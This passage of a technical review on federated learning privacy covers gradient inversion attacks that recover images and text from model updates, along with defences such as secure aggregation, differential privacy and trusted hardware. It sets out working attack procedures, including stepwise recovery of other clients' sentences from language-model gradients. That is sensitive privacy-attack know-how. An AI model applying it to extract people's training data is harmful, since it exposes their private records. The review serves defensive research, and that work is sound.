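| PI-SME | 26.5 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

After 100 steps on CIFAR-100, PI-SME reduces the typical pixel error from 18% of the brightness range to 5%. After 250 steps, it reduces the error from 24% to 7%.

PI-SME may no longer outperform NL-SME. Xia and colleagues report that the current version of NL-SME scores 26.1 dB after 100 steps and 23.9 dB after 250. The two papers tested different runs, but SME's scores on CIFAR-100 were almost the same in both, so PI-SME and NL-SME are probably about equally good.

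Searching for longer doesn't help much. When Ghosh and Bhattacharya ran the earlier NL-SME for 7,000 iterations instead of 1,000 on clients that had taken 250 steps, PSNR fell from 20.2 to 19.3 dB, even though the measured match between the gradient and the update kept improving. That version could rescale each entry of the gradient before the comparison, which improved the match without improving the images.

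### Known labels and untrained networks

Only Dimitrov and colleagues report how well their attack works with both estimated and known labels. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko assume that the attacker has already recovered the labels, and Xia and colleagues give every attack the true labels. Ghosh and Bhattacharya infer the labels from the update to the last layer and keep them fixed, but they don't report how many were wrong. The PSNR figures for these methods may therefore be higher than an attacker could achieve if it had to estimate labels after hundreds of steps. On FEMNIST, replacing true label counts with estimates lowered the simulation's recovery rate from 65.5% to 48.5% after 100 steps, and by more than half after 500.

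The main results also come from networks with random parameters, as in the first round of training from scratch. With true label counts, Dimitrov and colleagues' attack on FEMNIST recovered 65.5% of the characters in round 1, 58.8% in round 6 and 38.4% in round 11. Xia and colleagues followed one client and found that all six attacks they tried did worse after 20 rounds than at the start. By then, simulation had a higher PSNR than NL-SME, so the ranking on untrained networks may not hold for trained ones.

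The networks were also small, usually with two convolutional layers, and the images in the main tests were at most 32 pixels wide. In the FEMNIST network, about 98% of the parameters belong to one fully connected layer, the type of layer that leaks its inputs most directly. Clients used plain SGD, and Zhu, Yao and Blaschko warn that Adam might interfere with SME. None of the experiments attacked a deployed model.

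### What local steps hide

Under these conditions, local steps hide the individual gradients, but an attacker may still be able to recover the images. Adding more steps also does not make an attack steadily harder. Xia and colleagues varied the number of steps from 5 to 250 for clients with 50 photographs, and their attack worked best at 25 steps, or five epochs. Some repetition helps the attacker, but beyond that point the growing distance between the two observed models outweighs the benefit.

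This range includes settings that already save most of the communication, such as the 12 local steps that cut the number of rounds almost tenfold in McMahan and colleagues' test on shuffled digits. Taking enough local steps to save this much communication doesn't reliably protect a client's images.

The amount of data seems to offer more protection. The clients in that test had 600 images each, while most of these attacks targeted 50 or fewer. An update stays the same size however many images contributed to it, so with more images an attacker has to recover more unknowns from the same number of values. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko found that every method did worse as they increased the number of photographs from 50 to 200, and wrote in 2023 that no existing attack could recover a few hundred. Xia and colleagues saw the same decline up to 200. In both tests, clients with more images also took more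 local steps, so the two effects are hard to separate.

A client's images are also harder to reconstruct when they fall into only a few categories. When Ghosh and Bhattacharya reduced the number of categories in a client's batch from 100 to 10, all three surrogate attacks recovered worse images, though PI-SME's worsened the least. Fewer categories leave less independent information in the last layer's update. The randomly chosen CIFAR-100 photographs in most of these tests cover about 40 categories per client, which favours the attacker. A real client whose photographs nearly all show the same few things would be harder to attack this way, though its labels would be easier to guess.

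## How serious the leakage is in realistic training

Most of the attacks in the last section targeted small networks with random parameters. Valadi and colleagues studied what an honest-but-curious server could recover from the larger image models that engineers deploy. They concluded that reconstruction is unlikely with modern, performance-optimised models, even when a client trains on a single image. Their conclusion applies only to images and to attackers who have no separate model of what the client's images look like. Attacks on text have been much more successful.

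### Whether the gradient points to the image

When an attack fails, the gradient may contain too little information, or the search may simply have got stuck. Valadi and colleagues designed a test to help tell these apart. It requires the true image, so it is a tool for researchers and not for attackers. The test starts from random noise $x_0$ and moves in a straight line to the true image $x^*$:

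$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\, x^*, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At regular points along the line, the program measures how much a step toward the true image reduces the mismatch between the gradients, and compares this with ten random steps of the same length. The score is the share of points at which at least one random step reduces the mismatch more. A score of 0 means that the step toward the true image was the best at every point. If the true direction were no better than a random one, the score would be about 0.91, because one of the ten random steps would be the best of the eleven 10 times out of 11.

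The results depend on batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts the mean from its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. The layer calculates both from the client's current images in training mode and uses stored averages in inference mode.

Valadi and colleagues applied the test to three object detectors, which find and label the objects in a photograph. They also ran full attacks, giving the attacker the labels and the gradient of a single image.

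| Detector | Score, training mode | Score, inference mode | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faint structure, in inference mode only |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | Nothing recognisable |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | Nothing recognisable |

In training mode, the scores are close to chance. YOLOv8-nano's one weakness appeared only outside training mode, and engineers don't normally train it that way.

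A low score doesn't guarantee an attack will work. Two image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, scored 0.09 and 0.01 on small photographs, but the attack still failed on them. When the researchers started the attack from a noisy copy of the true image, the result was no better than that copy. They think many different images fit these models' gradients about equally well.

### How a model's design affects leakage

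The order of operations inside a network can determine whether an attack works. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth and width, using batches of 16 CIFAR-10 photographs. One normalises values before each convolution and the other after. In training mode, the attack recovered recognisable content from the first version but nothing meaningful from the second. The second also leaked when clients used inference mode.

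This is probably because the mean and standard deviation are constants in inference mode but depend on the client's own images in training mode, so each pixel affects the gradient in a more complicated way during training.

Batch normalisation can also give the server extra information, because clients often return the layer's running averages with the model. By default, each new running mean is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's mean, so the server can calculate the batch's mean exactly:

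$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}$$

If a running mean rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the batch's mean was 0.70. Steering the search toward these exact values improved the reconstructions from the first ResNet. But the formula holds only after a single local step.

Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) had already reported, in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, that existing attacks were impractical when clients updated these running averages for normalisation. They developed an attack that worked, but according to Valadi and colleagues, it relied heavily on the predictable structure of medical images.

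The largest models in the newer tests were five classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at 224 by 224 pixels. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch made its reconstruction almost pure noise. SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T leaked traces of overall colour, and MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 leaked almost nothing. Like the resistant ResNet, SwinV2-T normalises later in each block than Swin-T does. This may explain why it leaked less than Swin-T, but the two Swin models also differ in other ways. A version of SwinV2-T adapted to 32-pixel images leaked accurate reconstructions, so results on small images are a poor guide to how the same design behaves at full size.

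Several reviews suggest that the leakage is limited in realistic training. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some attacks became much weaker without their strong assumptions. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, concluded that the threat to practical systems is limited and depends on the local training, the model and any processing of the gradients before upload. According to Valadi and colleagues, *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) and a review by Carletti and others reach the same central conclusion. Carletti's review also observed that newer attacks still match gradients much as the 2019 attack did, and differ mainly in what they assume.

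The evidence from the large models has important gaps. The researchers used one target image per setting and chose the ImageNet one because Swin-T leaked it easily, so the other models might leak more of a different image. Their test couldn't separate vulnerable from resistant models at ImageNet resolution, so the failed attacks are the only evidence there. Each client also took only one local step. Valadi and colleagues consider this the most favourable setting for the attacker, but Dimitrov and colleagues' attack recovered more images after five epochs than after one, so a single step may not be the worst case.

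Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company with an interest in the answer. They are open about the limits of their results, though, and warn that common medical-imaging models, which are often small and work at low resolution, resemble the designs that leaked data.

### Attackers who know what images look like

An attacker can narrow the search with a generator, a network trained on public images that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture $G(z)$. The attack then looks for the $z$ whose picture would produce the observed gradient $g$:

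$$\min_z\ \mathrm{distance}\big(\nabla \ell(w;\, G(z),\, y),\ g\big)$$

An attacker can use knowledge learned from other images to rule out most of the meaningless images that happen to fit the gradient. Valadi and colleagues left out attacks of this kind because the server may have no images resembling the clients', and they state that their conclusions don't extend to these attacks. They cite GradViT, an attack that reconstructed 224-pixel photographs from the gradients of vision transformers using statistics stored in another pretrained network.

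*Breaking the Privacy Promise* tested a generative attack on a vision transformer that clients fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. Adapters give the server less information, because the gradient has about 3.5 million entries at rank 128, compared with 21 million for full fine-tuning. Vision transformers also cut each image into patches, and jumbled patches can produce nearly the same gradient as the correct arrangement. The server therefore adds trainable position parameters to the model, and their gradients help it work out where each patch belongs.

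The table gives PSNR in dB with and without these added parameters. The attacker knows the labels.

| Client's data | Local steps | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 photograph | 1 | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| Four CIFAR-10 photographs | 1 | 12.1 | 21.0 |
| One photograph of a face | 1 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| One photograph of a car | 1 | 9.0 | 20.8 |
| Sixteen CIFAR-10 photographs | 8 | 10.8 | 13.6 |

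The generator's training data doesn't need to match the client's images exactly. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 still gave 24.2 dB on a photograph from CIFAR-100. The position parameters matter much more. An honest operator would have little reason to add them, since they raised the model's accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 85.0% on cars.

The attack was far less successful against FedAvg. With 16 photographs and two to eight local steps, it scored 13.1 to 13.6 dB, while GradViT scored 14.0 to 14.1 dB without the added parameters. Adapters evidently don't prevent leakage from a very small batch, but these results give little reason to think the attack still works after local training.

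### Recovering text

Text is easier to attack than images in one respect. Words come from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can test candidates and confirm an exact match, whereas a pixel can take almost any value.

The LAMP attack (2022) searches for word vectors as the 2019 attack did, and uses a language model to find a plausible word order. DAGER (2024) directly tests candidate tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process. The weight gradient in the first attention layer consists of mixtures of the vectors of the tokens in the batch, so the server can check whether a particular token's vector fits into those mixtures. When the batch contains few tokens, tokens that aren't in it almost always fail this check.

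This check stops working once a batch contains about 768 tokens, such as 48 sentences of 16 tokens each. GPT-2 represents each token by 768 numbers, so the mixtures can then produce any vector, and every token in the vocabulary passes.

*FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses the same mixtures to guide a gradient-matching search and compares this attack with the two older ones. The server had the gradient of one batch from the language model BERT. The table shows ROUGE-2 scores out of 100, which measure how many pairs of adjacent words the recovered text shares with the original.

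| Text | Sentences or notes per batch | LAMP | DAGER | FedSpy-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences (CoLA) | 1 | 45.5 | 99.3 | 93.9 |
| | 4 | 6.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| | 8 | 4.9 | 44.3 | 71.9 |
| Clinical notes (MIMIC-III) | 1 | 10.0 | 42.2 | 56.7 |
| | 4 | 1.4 | 31.3 | 52.6 |
| | 8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 30.6 |

FedSpy-LLM's score on clinical notes with GPT-2 fell from 70.4 for batches of 16 to 39.4 for batches of 32 and 7.6 for batches of 128. Fine-tuning with adapters made recovery harder but did not stop it. A variant of LoRA reduced the score from 93.1 to 36.3 for batches of four short sentences on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

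*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest attack, in which one client attacks others without access to the server. The attacker sees only the shared model before and after a round. It works out the average gradient from the difference and subtracts its own contribution.

The attack then proceeds in four stages:

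1. It lists the tokens that the other clients used, which it can read from the embedding layer's gradient.
2. It builds candidate sentences token by token, guided by the output layer's gradient and by how probable the model considers each continuation.
3. It computes each candidate's own gradient and keeps the sentence only if that gradient is present in the observed one at a consistent strength.
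4. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and searches what remains for more.

In one test on Pythia-160M, a small language model, four other clients each contributed 32 sentences from film reviews, cut to at most 16 tokens. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51, and repeated subtraction found the other 49. Together, the batches contained up to 2,048 tokens, although this model also uses 768 numbers per token. The attack recovered 41% to 43% of the sentences when there were 512 shorter ones, and almost none with the largest batches.

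The average of these clients' gradients equals the gradient on their combined data, so a server could also use this attack on a single client that holds 128 sentences.

However, the attack works fully only on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, which compute attention and the feed-forward step in parallel, and only when clients fine-tune all the parameters. On GPT-2, Shrikanth and colleagues used a reduced version that accepted 57 sentences over 12 tests, 38 of which were correct. GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output words, as small models for phones usually do, and this makes it harder to tell which tokens a client typed.

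The attack's derivation also assumes that every client sends a single gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues report the same recovery rate in 20 FedAvg configurations with different numbers of local steps and learning rates. This suggests that the clients' models stayed close to the starting model during local training, because the attack computes every candidate's gradient at that model.

### Why the scores can mislead

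PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, so a useless image can score surprisingly well and a revealing one can score badly. If the pixels of a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a flat rectangle in its average colour scores 12 dB, only slightly below the FedAvg reconstructions at 13 to 14 dB. If an attacker recovers a pattern of black and white stripes perfectly, but shifted by the width of one stripe, the PSNR is 0 dB.

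Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares patterns of brightness and contrast, and a perfect match scores 1. An attack that recovers little more than colour can score nearly as high as one that recovers a recognisable image. In Valadi and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the recognisable reconstruction from Swin-T scored 0.387 and the traces of colour from ConvNeXt-T scored 0.343. Recognisable reconstructions from ResNet-18, on smaller photographs, scored only 0.054. Because SSIM can mislead in these ways, the researchers also judged the images by eye.

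The best attack can depend on the measure. After eight local steps in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, GradViT had the best PSNR, an older attack called APRIL had the best SSIM, and the generative attack had the best LPIPS, which compares images using features from a neural network. Without the position parameters, the generative attack had the worst PSNR and SSIM of the three but still the best LPIPS, perhaps because a generator's output looks like a photograph even when it shows the wrong thing.

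Counting only exact matches can hide leakage in text. In Shrikanth and colleagues' tests, DAGER recovered no complete sentences, even from small batches. But DAGER can't recover the last token of a sentence when a model trains on next-word prediction, because the model never receives that token as input. A sentence missing only its last token therefore counts as a complete failure. Conversely, a reconstruction with a high ROUGE score may omit the one name or diagnosis that matters.

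A failed attack also sets no upper limit on what a better one could recover. For YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, the mismatch between gradients varies by only about $10^{-10}$ between random noise and the true image. The attack produced a uniform image with standard single-precision arithmetic but recovered visible structure from the same gradient with double precision. Only a formal guarantee, such as differential privacy, limits what future attacks could recover.

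### Can clients detect a malicious server?

A malicious server that alters the model may leave traces. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) presents checks that clients can run themselves. One check looks for weights that are too regular to have come from training, such as many nearly identical neurons. The others run the new model and the client's previous one on the client's own data and compare their losses and gradients. In 22 simulated set-ups covering four recent attacks, the checks caught every manipulated model. At standard settings they also flagged up to 34% of legitimate rounds. More conservative settings reduced this to about 4% and still caught nearly all attacks. Even at 4%, a client that rejected every flagged model would wrongly miss about eight rounds out of 200. An attacker who knew about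 the checks might be able to evade them. The checks would probably not flag the position parameters in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, which are part of the agreed architecture from the start.

### The Swedish hospital case

This uncertainty affects real projects, such as the Swedish heart-failure pilot, which ended after a warning about its locally trained weights. According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection considered gradient inversion difficult in its 2023 report, but thought someone could still use it to reconstruct private information from another participant. Valadi and colleagues write that the pilot had clear potential to improve care.

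The authority was reasonably concerned about what an attacker might be able to do, but Valadi and colleagues don't report that anyone recovered a patient's record. Their experiments can't show whether an attacker could have done so, because they used images, while the pilot's models used tables of patient data. A server could recover a single record from a small, fully connected model by division, but an update that combines hundreds of patients' records is much harder to invert. A useful risk assessment for a hospital would therefore have to test the actual model with realistic numbers of patients and local steps.

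## What has to be added to limit the leakage

A FedAvg server needs only the average of the updates, but it receives each one separately, and most of the attacks so far depend on having those individual updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing any individual update. Differential privacy limits what that sum, and the model trained from it, can reveal about any one client. Google's newest system also uses hardware that lets outsiders verify which program handles the data.

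### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients have updates of 3, 5 and −2. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client in the pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

| | Client A | Client B | Client C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 3 | 5 | −2 | 6 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +7 | −7 | | 0 |
| Mask shared by A and C | −4 | | +4 | 0 |
| Mask shared by B and C | | +10 | −10 | 0 |
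| Sent to the server | 6 | 8 | −8 | 6 |

The server adds 6, 8 and −8 and gets the correct total of 6 without seeing any of the updates.

In practice the arithmetic wraps around, as on a clock. If it wraps at 100, client C sends 92 instead of −8, and the three messages add up to 106, which wraps to 6. The clients draw their masks uniformly at random from 0 to 99, so every masked value is equally likely whatever the update was. This requires the clients to round their updates to whole numbers first.

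Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, turned this idea into a protocol for phones. A real update has up to millions of entries, and each needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging millions of random numbers, each pair of phones agrees on a short seed, which both expand into the same list of masks. Phones usually can't contact one another directly, so they exchange public keys through the server. Each pair then derives its seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a method for computing a shared secret from public messages. The server can't compute the seed from the keys it relays.

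### Weights and dropouts

FedAvg weights each update by the client's number of examples, but the server doesn't need to know the individual counts. Each client multiplies its update by its count, then masks both the result and the count before sending them. In the hand-worked round earlier, client A had one example and an update of 0.75, and client B had three examples and an update of −0.75. They would mask and submit (1, 0.75) and (3, −2.25). The server learns only the sums, 4 and −1.5, and divides the second by the first to get the weighted average of −0.375.

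Dropouts are harder to handle. If client C in the three-client example disconnects before sending its message, its masks no longer cancel. The server computes 6 + 8 = 14, but A's and B's updates add up to 8.

To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into shares at the start and sends an encrypted share to each of the others. A set number of shares, called the threshold, is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. When C drops out, the server collects shares of C's key from the remaining clients and rebuilds it. The server can then recompute the leftover masks, −4 and 10, and subtract them from 14 to get 8.

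But if C was only slow and its message of −8 arrives after all, the server already knows both of C's masks and can work out that the update was −2. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add another mask of its own and split the seed for that mask into shares too. The other clients give the server shares of a client's key if it drops out, or shares of the seed for its own mask if its message arrives. Honest clients never hand over both for the same client, so a late message stays masked.

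The threshold also sets the minimum number of updates in the sum. With 1,000 clients and a threshold of 501, a server acting alone can't get the sum of fewer than 501 updates. Raising the threshold to 667 protects clients even if the server colludes with 333 of them, because the sum must then include updates from at least 334 other clients. If the server may be malicious, the protocol also needs a trusted registry of clients' identities and an extra exchange in which clients check that they all received the same list of dropouts from the server.

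### What secure aggregation costs

With 1,024 clients, about a million parameters and 16 bits per number, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from using 26 bits for every masked number, because the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers needs 26 bits.

Masking makes compression less useful. Rounding each number in an update from 32 bits to 4 normally makes the update eight times smaller. With 1,024 clients, each masked number would need 14 bits, which reduces the factor to 2.3. Sparsification loses even more of its benefit, because a masked zero looks like any other random number. Each client must therefore send every position, unless all clients send the same ones.

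Bonawitz and colleagues also measured computing time with 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, using single-threaded code on a workstation. Each client needed 1.7 seconds, and the server needed 4.9 seconds if nobody dropped out, 181 seconds if 10% did and 414 seconds if 30% did. Dropouts slow the server because it has to regenerate the mask between each missing client and each remaining one. On Google's phones, 6% to 10% typically dropped out. For a model with 1.4 million parameters, like Google's 2019 keyboard model, the server would need about 14 times as long, or more than 40 minutes at 10% dropout, without faster code or more machines.

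Researchers disagree about how demanding this is. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) calls the computational overhead small, while Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, call cryptographic defences prohibitive for devices with limited resources. The answer probably depends on the device, since a few seconds of computation hardly matter on a charging phone but may be too much for a battery-powered sensor.

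### Protocols that need only one message

The 2017 protocol takes at least four exchanges with the server, and a phone has to stay online throughout. The number of keys and shares each client handles also grows in proportion to the cohort size. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduced this growth to a power of the logarithm of the cohort size.

More recent protocols need only one message from most clients. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) proposed one, and Google researchers helped develop another called Willow, which appeared in 2025. According to Daly and colleagues, Google deployed Willow as the successor to the 2017 protocol in its earlier federated learning system.

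*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) outlines how a one-message protocol works at Google. In simplified form, each client adds a secret key to its value before sending it. With values of 3, 5 and −2 and keys of 20, 11 and 40, the server receives 23, 16 and 38, which total 77. A small committee of clients then helps the server obtain the sum of the keys, 71, without revealing any single key. The server subtracts 71 from 77 to get 6, the sum of the values. Only committee members have to come back online, and a phone rarely serves on a committee.

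In Willow, a committee also has to check that the server added everything up correctly, and the committee's work grows in proportion to the number of clients. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh et al., 2026) compresses this check into a short proof. With 8 million clients, a committee member can verify the proof in under a second, about 100,000 times faster than with Willow. *WillowFold* also identifies and closes a gap in Willow's security proof, which needed a stronger kind of zero-knowledge proof to rule out attacks in which someone submits a message derived from another client's encrypted one. In *DisAgg*, another recent design, a small committee of clients does the adding itself.

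### What the sum still reveals

With secure aggregation, the server still obtains the exact sum, which can be enough to recover data when the cohort is small. Given the true label counts, the simulation attack by Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 65.5% of the handwritten characters from a single client, 42.1% from the average of two clients and 29.7% from the average of four. They note that attacking the average of many clients remains an unsolved problem. Secure aggregation also makes it harder to tell which client a recovered example came from, though the content of a message may show who wrote it.

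Even in a large cohort, a malicious server can isolate one client's update by making all the other clients fake and setting their updates to zero. The sum is then the real client's update. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) calls this a Sybil attack. A registry of identities makes the attack harder, but clients have to trust whoever runs it.

An honest-but-curious server can compare rounds instead. If A, B and C produce a sum of 6 and A and B alone produce 8, C's update must be −2. Real updates change from round to round, so an attacker has to combine evidence from many rounds. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier attacks by honest-but-curious servers on securely aggregated updates worked this way, and presents an attack that needs only one round.

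In this attack, the server has two candidate updates and wants to know which one a client sent. The other clients' updates act as noise that hides the answer. How well they hide it depends on the separation $s$, the distance between the two candidates measured in standard deviations of that noise. If the noise is Gaussian and the server makes both kinds of mistake equally often, its error rate is

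$$\Phi(-s/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 1 gives an error rate of 31%, and a separation of 5 gives 0.6%.

One number from one client is easy to hide among numbers from 60 others. But an update has many numbers, and each gives the server a little more evidence. Ngo and colleagues show that if updates can point in any direction and only their length has a limit, the most distinguishable pair has a separation of at least

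$$s \ge 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of other clients. With 1.4 million parameters, it would take at least 5.6 million other clients to bring $s$ down to 1.

They tested the attack on the first round of FedAvg, with 60 to 90 clients and one local epoch. The server learned what updates usually look like by simulating 25,000 of them. For a model with only 210 parameters, trained on census records, both error rates could be as low as 0.5% at once. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 gave little extra protection, and a model with 7,850 parameters was even easier to attack.

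This is a worst-case test. The researchers searched thousands of simulated updates for a pair that was especially easy to tell apart, and the server had both updates in advance. Learning anything from the sum of 60 updates would be much harder for a server that didn't already have good candidates. Still, people can't rely on the rest of the cohort to hide them if their data is unusual.

The trained model can also reveal information to anyone who receives it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), which combines patient data from several institutions, notes that secure aggregation hides the intermediate messages but doesn't limit what the released result reveals about a donor.

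### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets such a limit. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of clients' data that are identical except that one of them lacks a single client. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

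A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for rare failures. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a client's taking part makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the client took part, seeing the result can raise that to at most 73%.

The limit also applies to anything computed later from the result, so it covers gradient inversion, membership inference and attacks not yet invented. It doesn't prevent a model from learning what many clients have in common, such as which word usually follows "see you".

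DP-FedAvg applies this to federated averaging, using the steps already described for Google's keyboard. Each client shortens any update longer than $c$ to that length, which is called clipping, and the server adds Gaussian noise to the sum before dividing by the cohort size $m$:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

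With a limit of 4, the updates 3, 5 and −2 become 3, 4 and −2. Removing any one client now changes the sum by at most 4, so engineers can calculate how much noise it takes to hide that change. For a single release with $\varepsilon$ below 1, Bonawitz and colleagues give the standard formula for the noise's standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

For $\varepsilon$ just under 1 and $\delta = 10^{-10}$, $\sigma$ is about $6.8c$.

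In a model with 1.4 million parameters, a typical entry of an update of length $c$ is about $c/1{,}200$. If the server averages 100 clients, the noise on each parameter is about 80 times as large as a typical entry. With 6,500 clients, the noise is only slightly larger than a typical entry, and much of it cancels over many rounds. Differential privacy is therefore much easier for a phone maker with millions of users than for a group of ten hospitals that wants to protect each hospital's whole dataset.

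Each round a client joins uses up more of its privacy budget. A related measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), expresses the privacy loss as a single number $\rho$ that adds up over releases. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $zc$, each release adds a loss of $\rho = 1/(2z^2)$, where $z$ is the noise multiplier. Google trains its keyboard models with a refinement called DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise across rounds so that part of it cancels later. The privacy loss then depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass between its contributions.

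Gboard began federated training in 2017 but had no formal differential privacy guarantees until 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024).

### Who adds the noise

Noise added by the server protects clients against anyone who later sees the model, but not against the server, which receives the updates before adding the noise. Clients also have to trust the server to add it.

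In local differential privacy, each device adds the full amount of noise to its own update before uploading it. The server never receives an unprotected update, but the sum contains every client's noise. Because the clients' noise is independent, its standard deviation in the sum grows with the square root of the number of clients. With 1,024 clients, the sum is 32 times as noisy as when the server adds the noise once.

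Secure aggregation can avoid most of this penalty. With 1,024 clients, each device adds noise with only 1/32 of the full standard deviation, and the noise in the sum then has the full standard deviation. Each device's noise would barely hide its update on its own, but the masks already hide individual updates.

| Who adds the noise | Noise in the sum of 1,024 updates | Protects against people who see the model | Protects against the server |
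|---|---|---|---|
| The server | $\sigma$ | Yes | No |
| Each device, in full | $32\sigma$ | Yes | Yes |
| Each device, in part, with secure aggregation | $\sigma$ | Yes | Yes, if enough other clients are genuine |

Google's earlier system used the combined method in the last row. With that method, each client's protection depends on noise from the other clients. If some drop out, the sum contains too little noise, and if most of the cohort is fake, the real clients have almost no noise protecting them. Eichner and colleagues add that models trained this way are still less accurate than those trained with a trusted server. The best methods require whoever adds the noise to keep track of earlier rounds or to choose clients by a complicated random scheme, and both are difficult when the noise comes from thousands of separate phones.

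### Why noise alone is not a guarantee

Noise can weaken an attack without providing differential privacy. Dimitrov and colleagues had clients add noise to their updates without clipping them, then attacked the updates using known label counts. They measured accuracy after 250 rounds of training with ten clients per round.

| Defence | Characters recovered | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 70.1% |
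| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 48.0% | 68.9% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.03 | 17.2% | 66.1% |
| Deleting each entry with probability 0.5 | 27.6% | 66.6% |

The stronger noise cut recovery by almost three quarters and lowered accuracy by four percentage points. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 hides a change of 0.01 in a parameter and barely affects a change of 3. Without clipping, an unusual client can send an update that large, so no value of $\varepsilon$ applies to every client. Dimitrov and colleagues point out that clipping would turn their defence into a standard form of differential privacy. Even then, the guarantee would be weak if the noise were small compared with the clipping limit.

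The 17.2% is also the result of only one attack, and an attacker who adapts to a defence may do better. Luo and colleagues examined five defences that prune or otherwise alter gradients, and concluded that attackers who knew how each one worked could bypass it. They did not include noise in that test because averaging over many simulated random draws, the usual way to defeat randomised defences, doesn't work against it.

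### Training inside trusted hardware

In Google's newer keyboard system, which Daly and colleagues announced in October 2026, the server adds the noise and outsiders can check that it does. The system relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the isolated hardware described earlier, in AMD and Intel processors. To prove what it is running, a TEE produces a signed fingerprint of its software, a process called attestation. Training proceeds as follows:

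1. An engineer writes the training program, including the steps that provide differential privacy. An access policy contains this program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it. The policy goes into a public log.
2. A phone gets an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. The phone checks that the log contains both the key service's software and the access policy.
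3. The phone encrypts its examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
4. When training begins, a TEE on the server proves to the key service what it is running. The key service releases the decryption keys only if the software and program match the policy.
5. This TEE runs the program and can pass some of the work to other TEEs after checking their attestations. The reported experiments used 14 machines.
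6. The program releases models with noise added. The operator never sees the examples or the intermediate results.

If an operator could use a crash to repeat a round with fresh noise, they could average the results and remove much of the noise. To prevent this, the key service records the latest release. For example, a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206 can restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't restart from an earlier state, because that would release the model from round 200 again.

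Takagi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, warn that a simple TEE design can be open to forking attacks, in which the operator runs several copies of a program from the same state. They propose having some clients audit proofs of what the server did. Google instead keeps the record on a cluster of TEEs that must agree on any change, and a program can release a result only by updating the record.

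Google had already moved some of its data analysis to TEEs. It used to add noise on each phone when looking for new words for Gboard in more than 900 languages, but InfoQ (2025) reports that it replaced this method with analysis in TEEs. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes the new system as one application of a framework that also covers machine learning.

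### The keyboard test

Daly and colleagues compared an English keyboard model trained in the new system with the one then in production, in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. The two models did equally well on key measures of usability, including how fast people typed and how often they changed Gboard's suggestions.

| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
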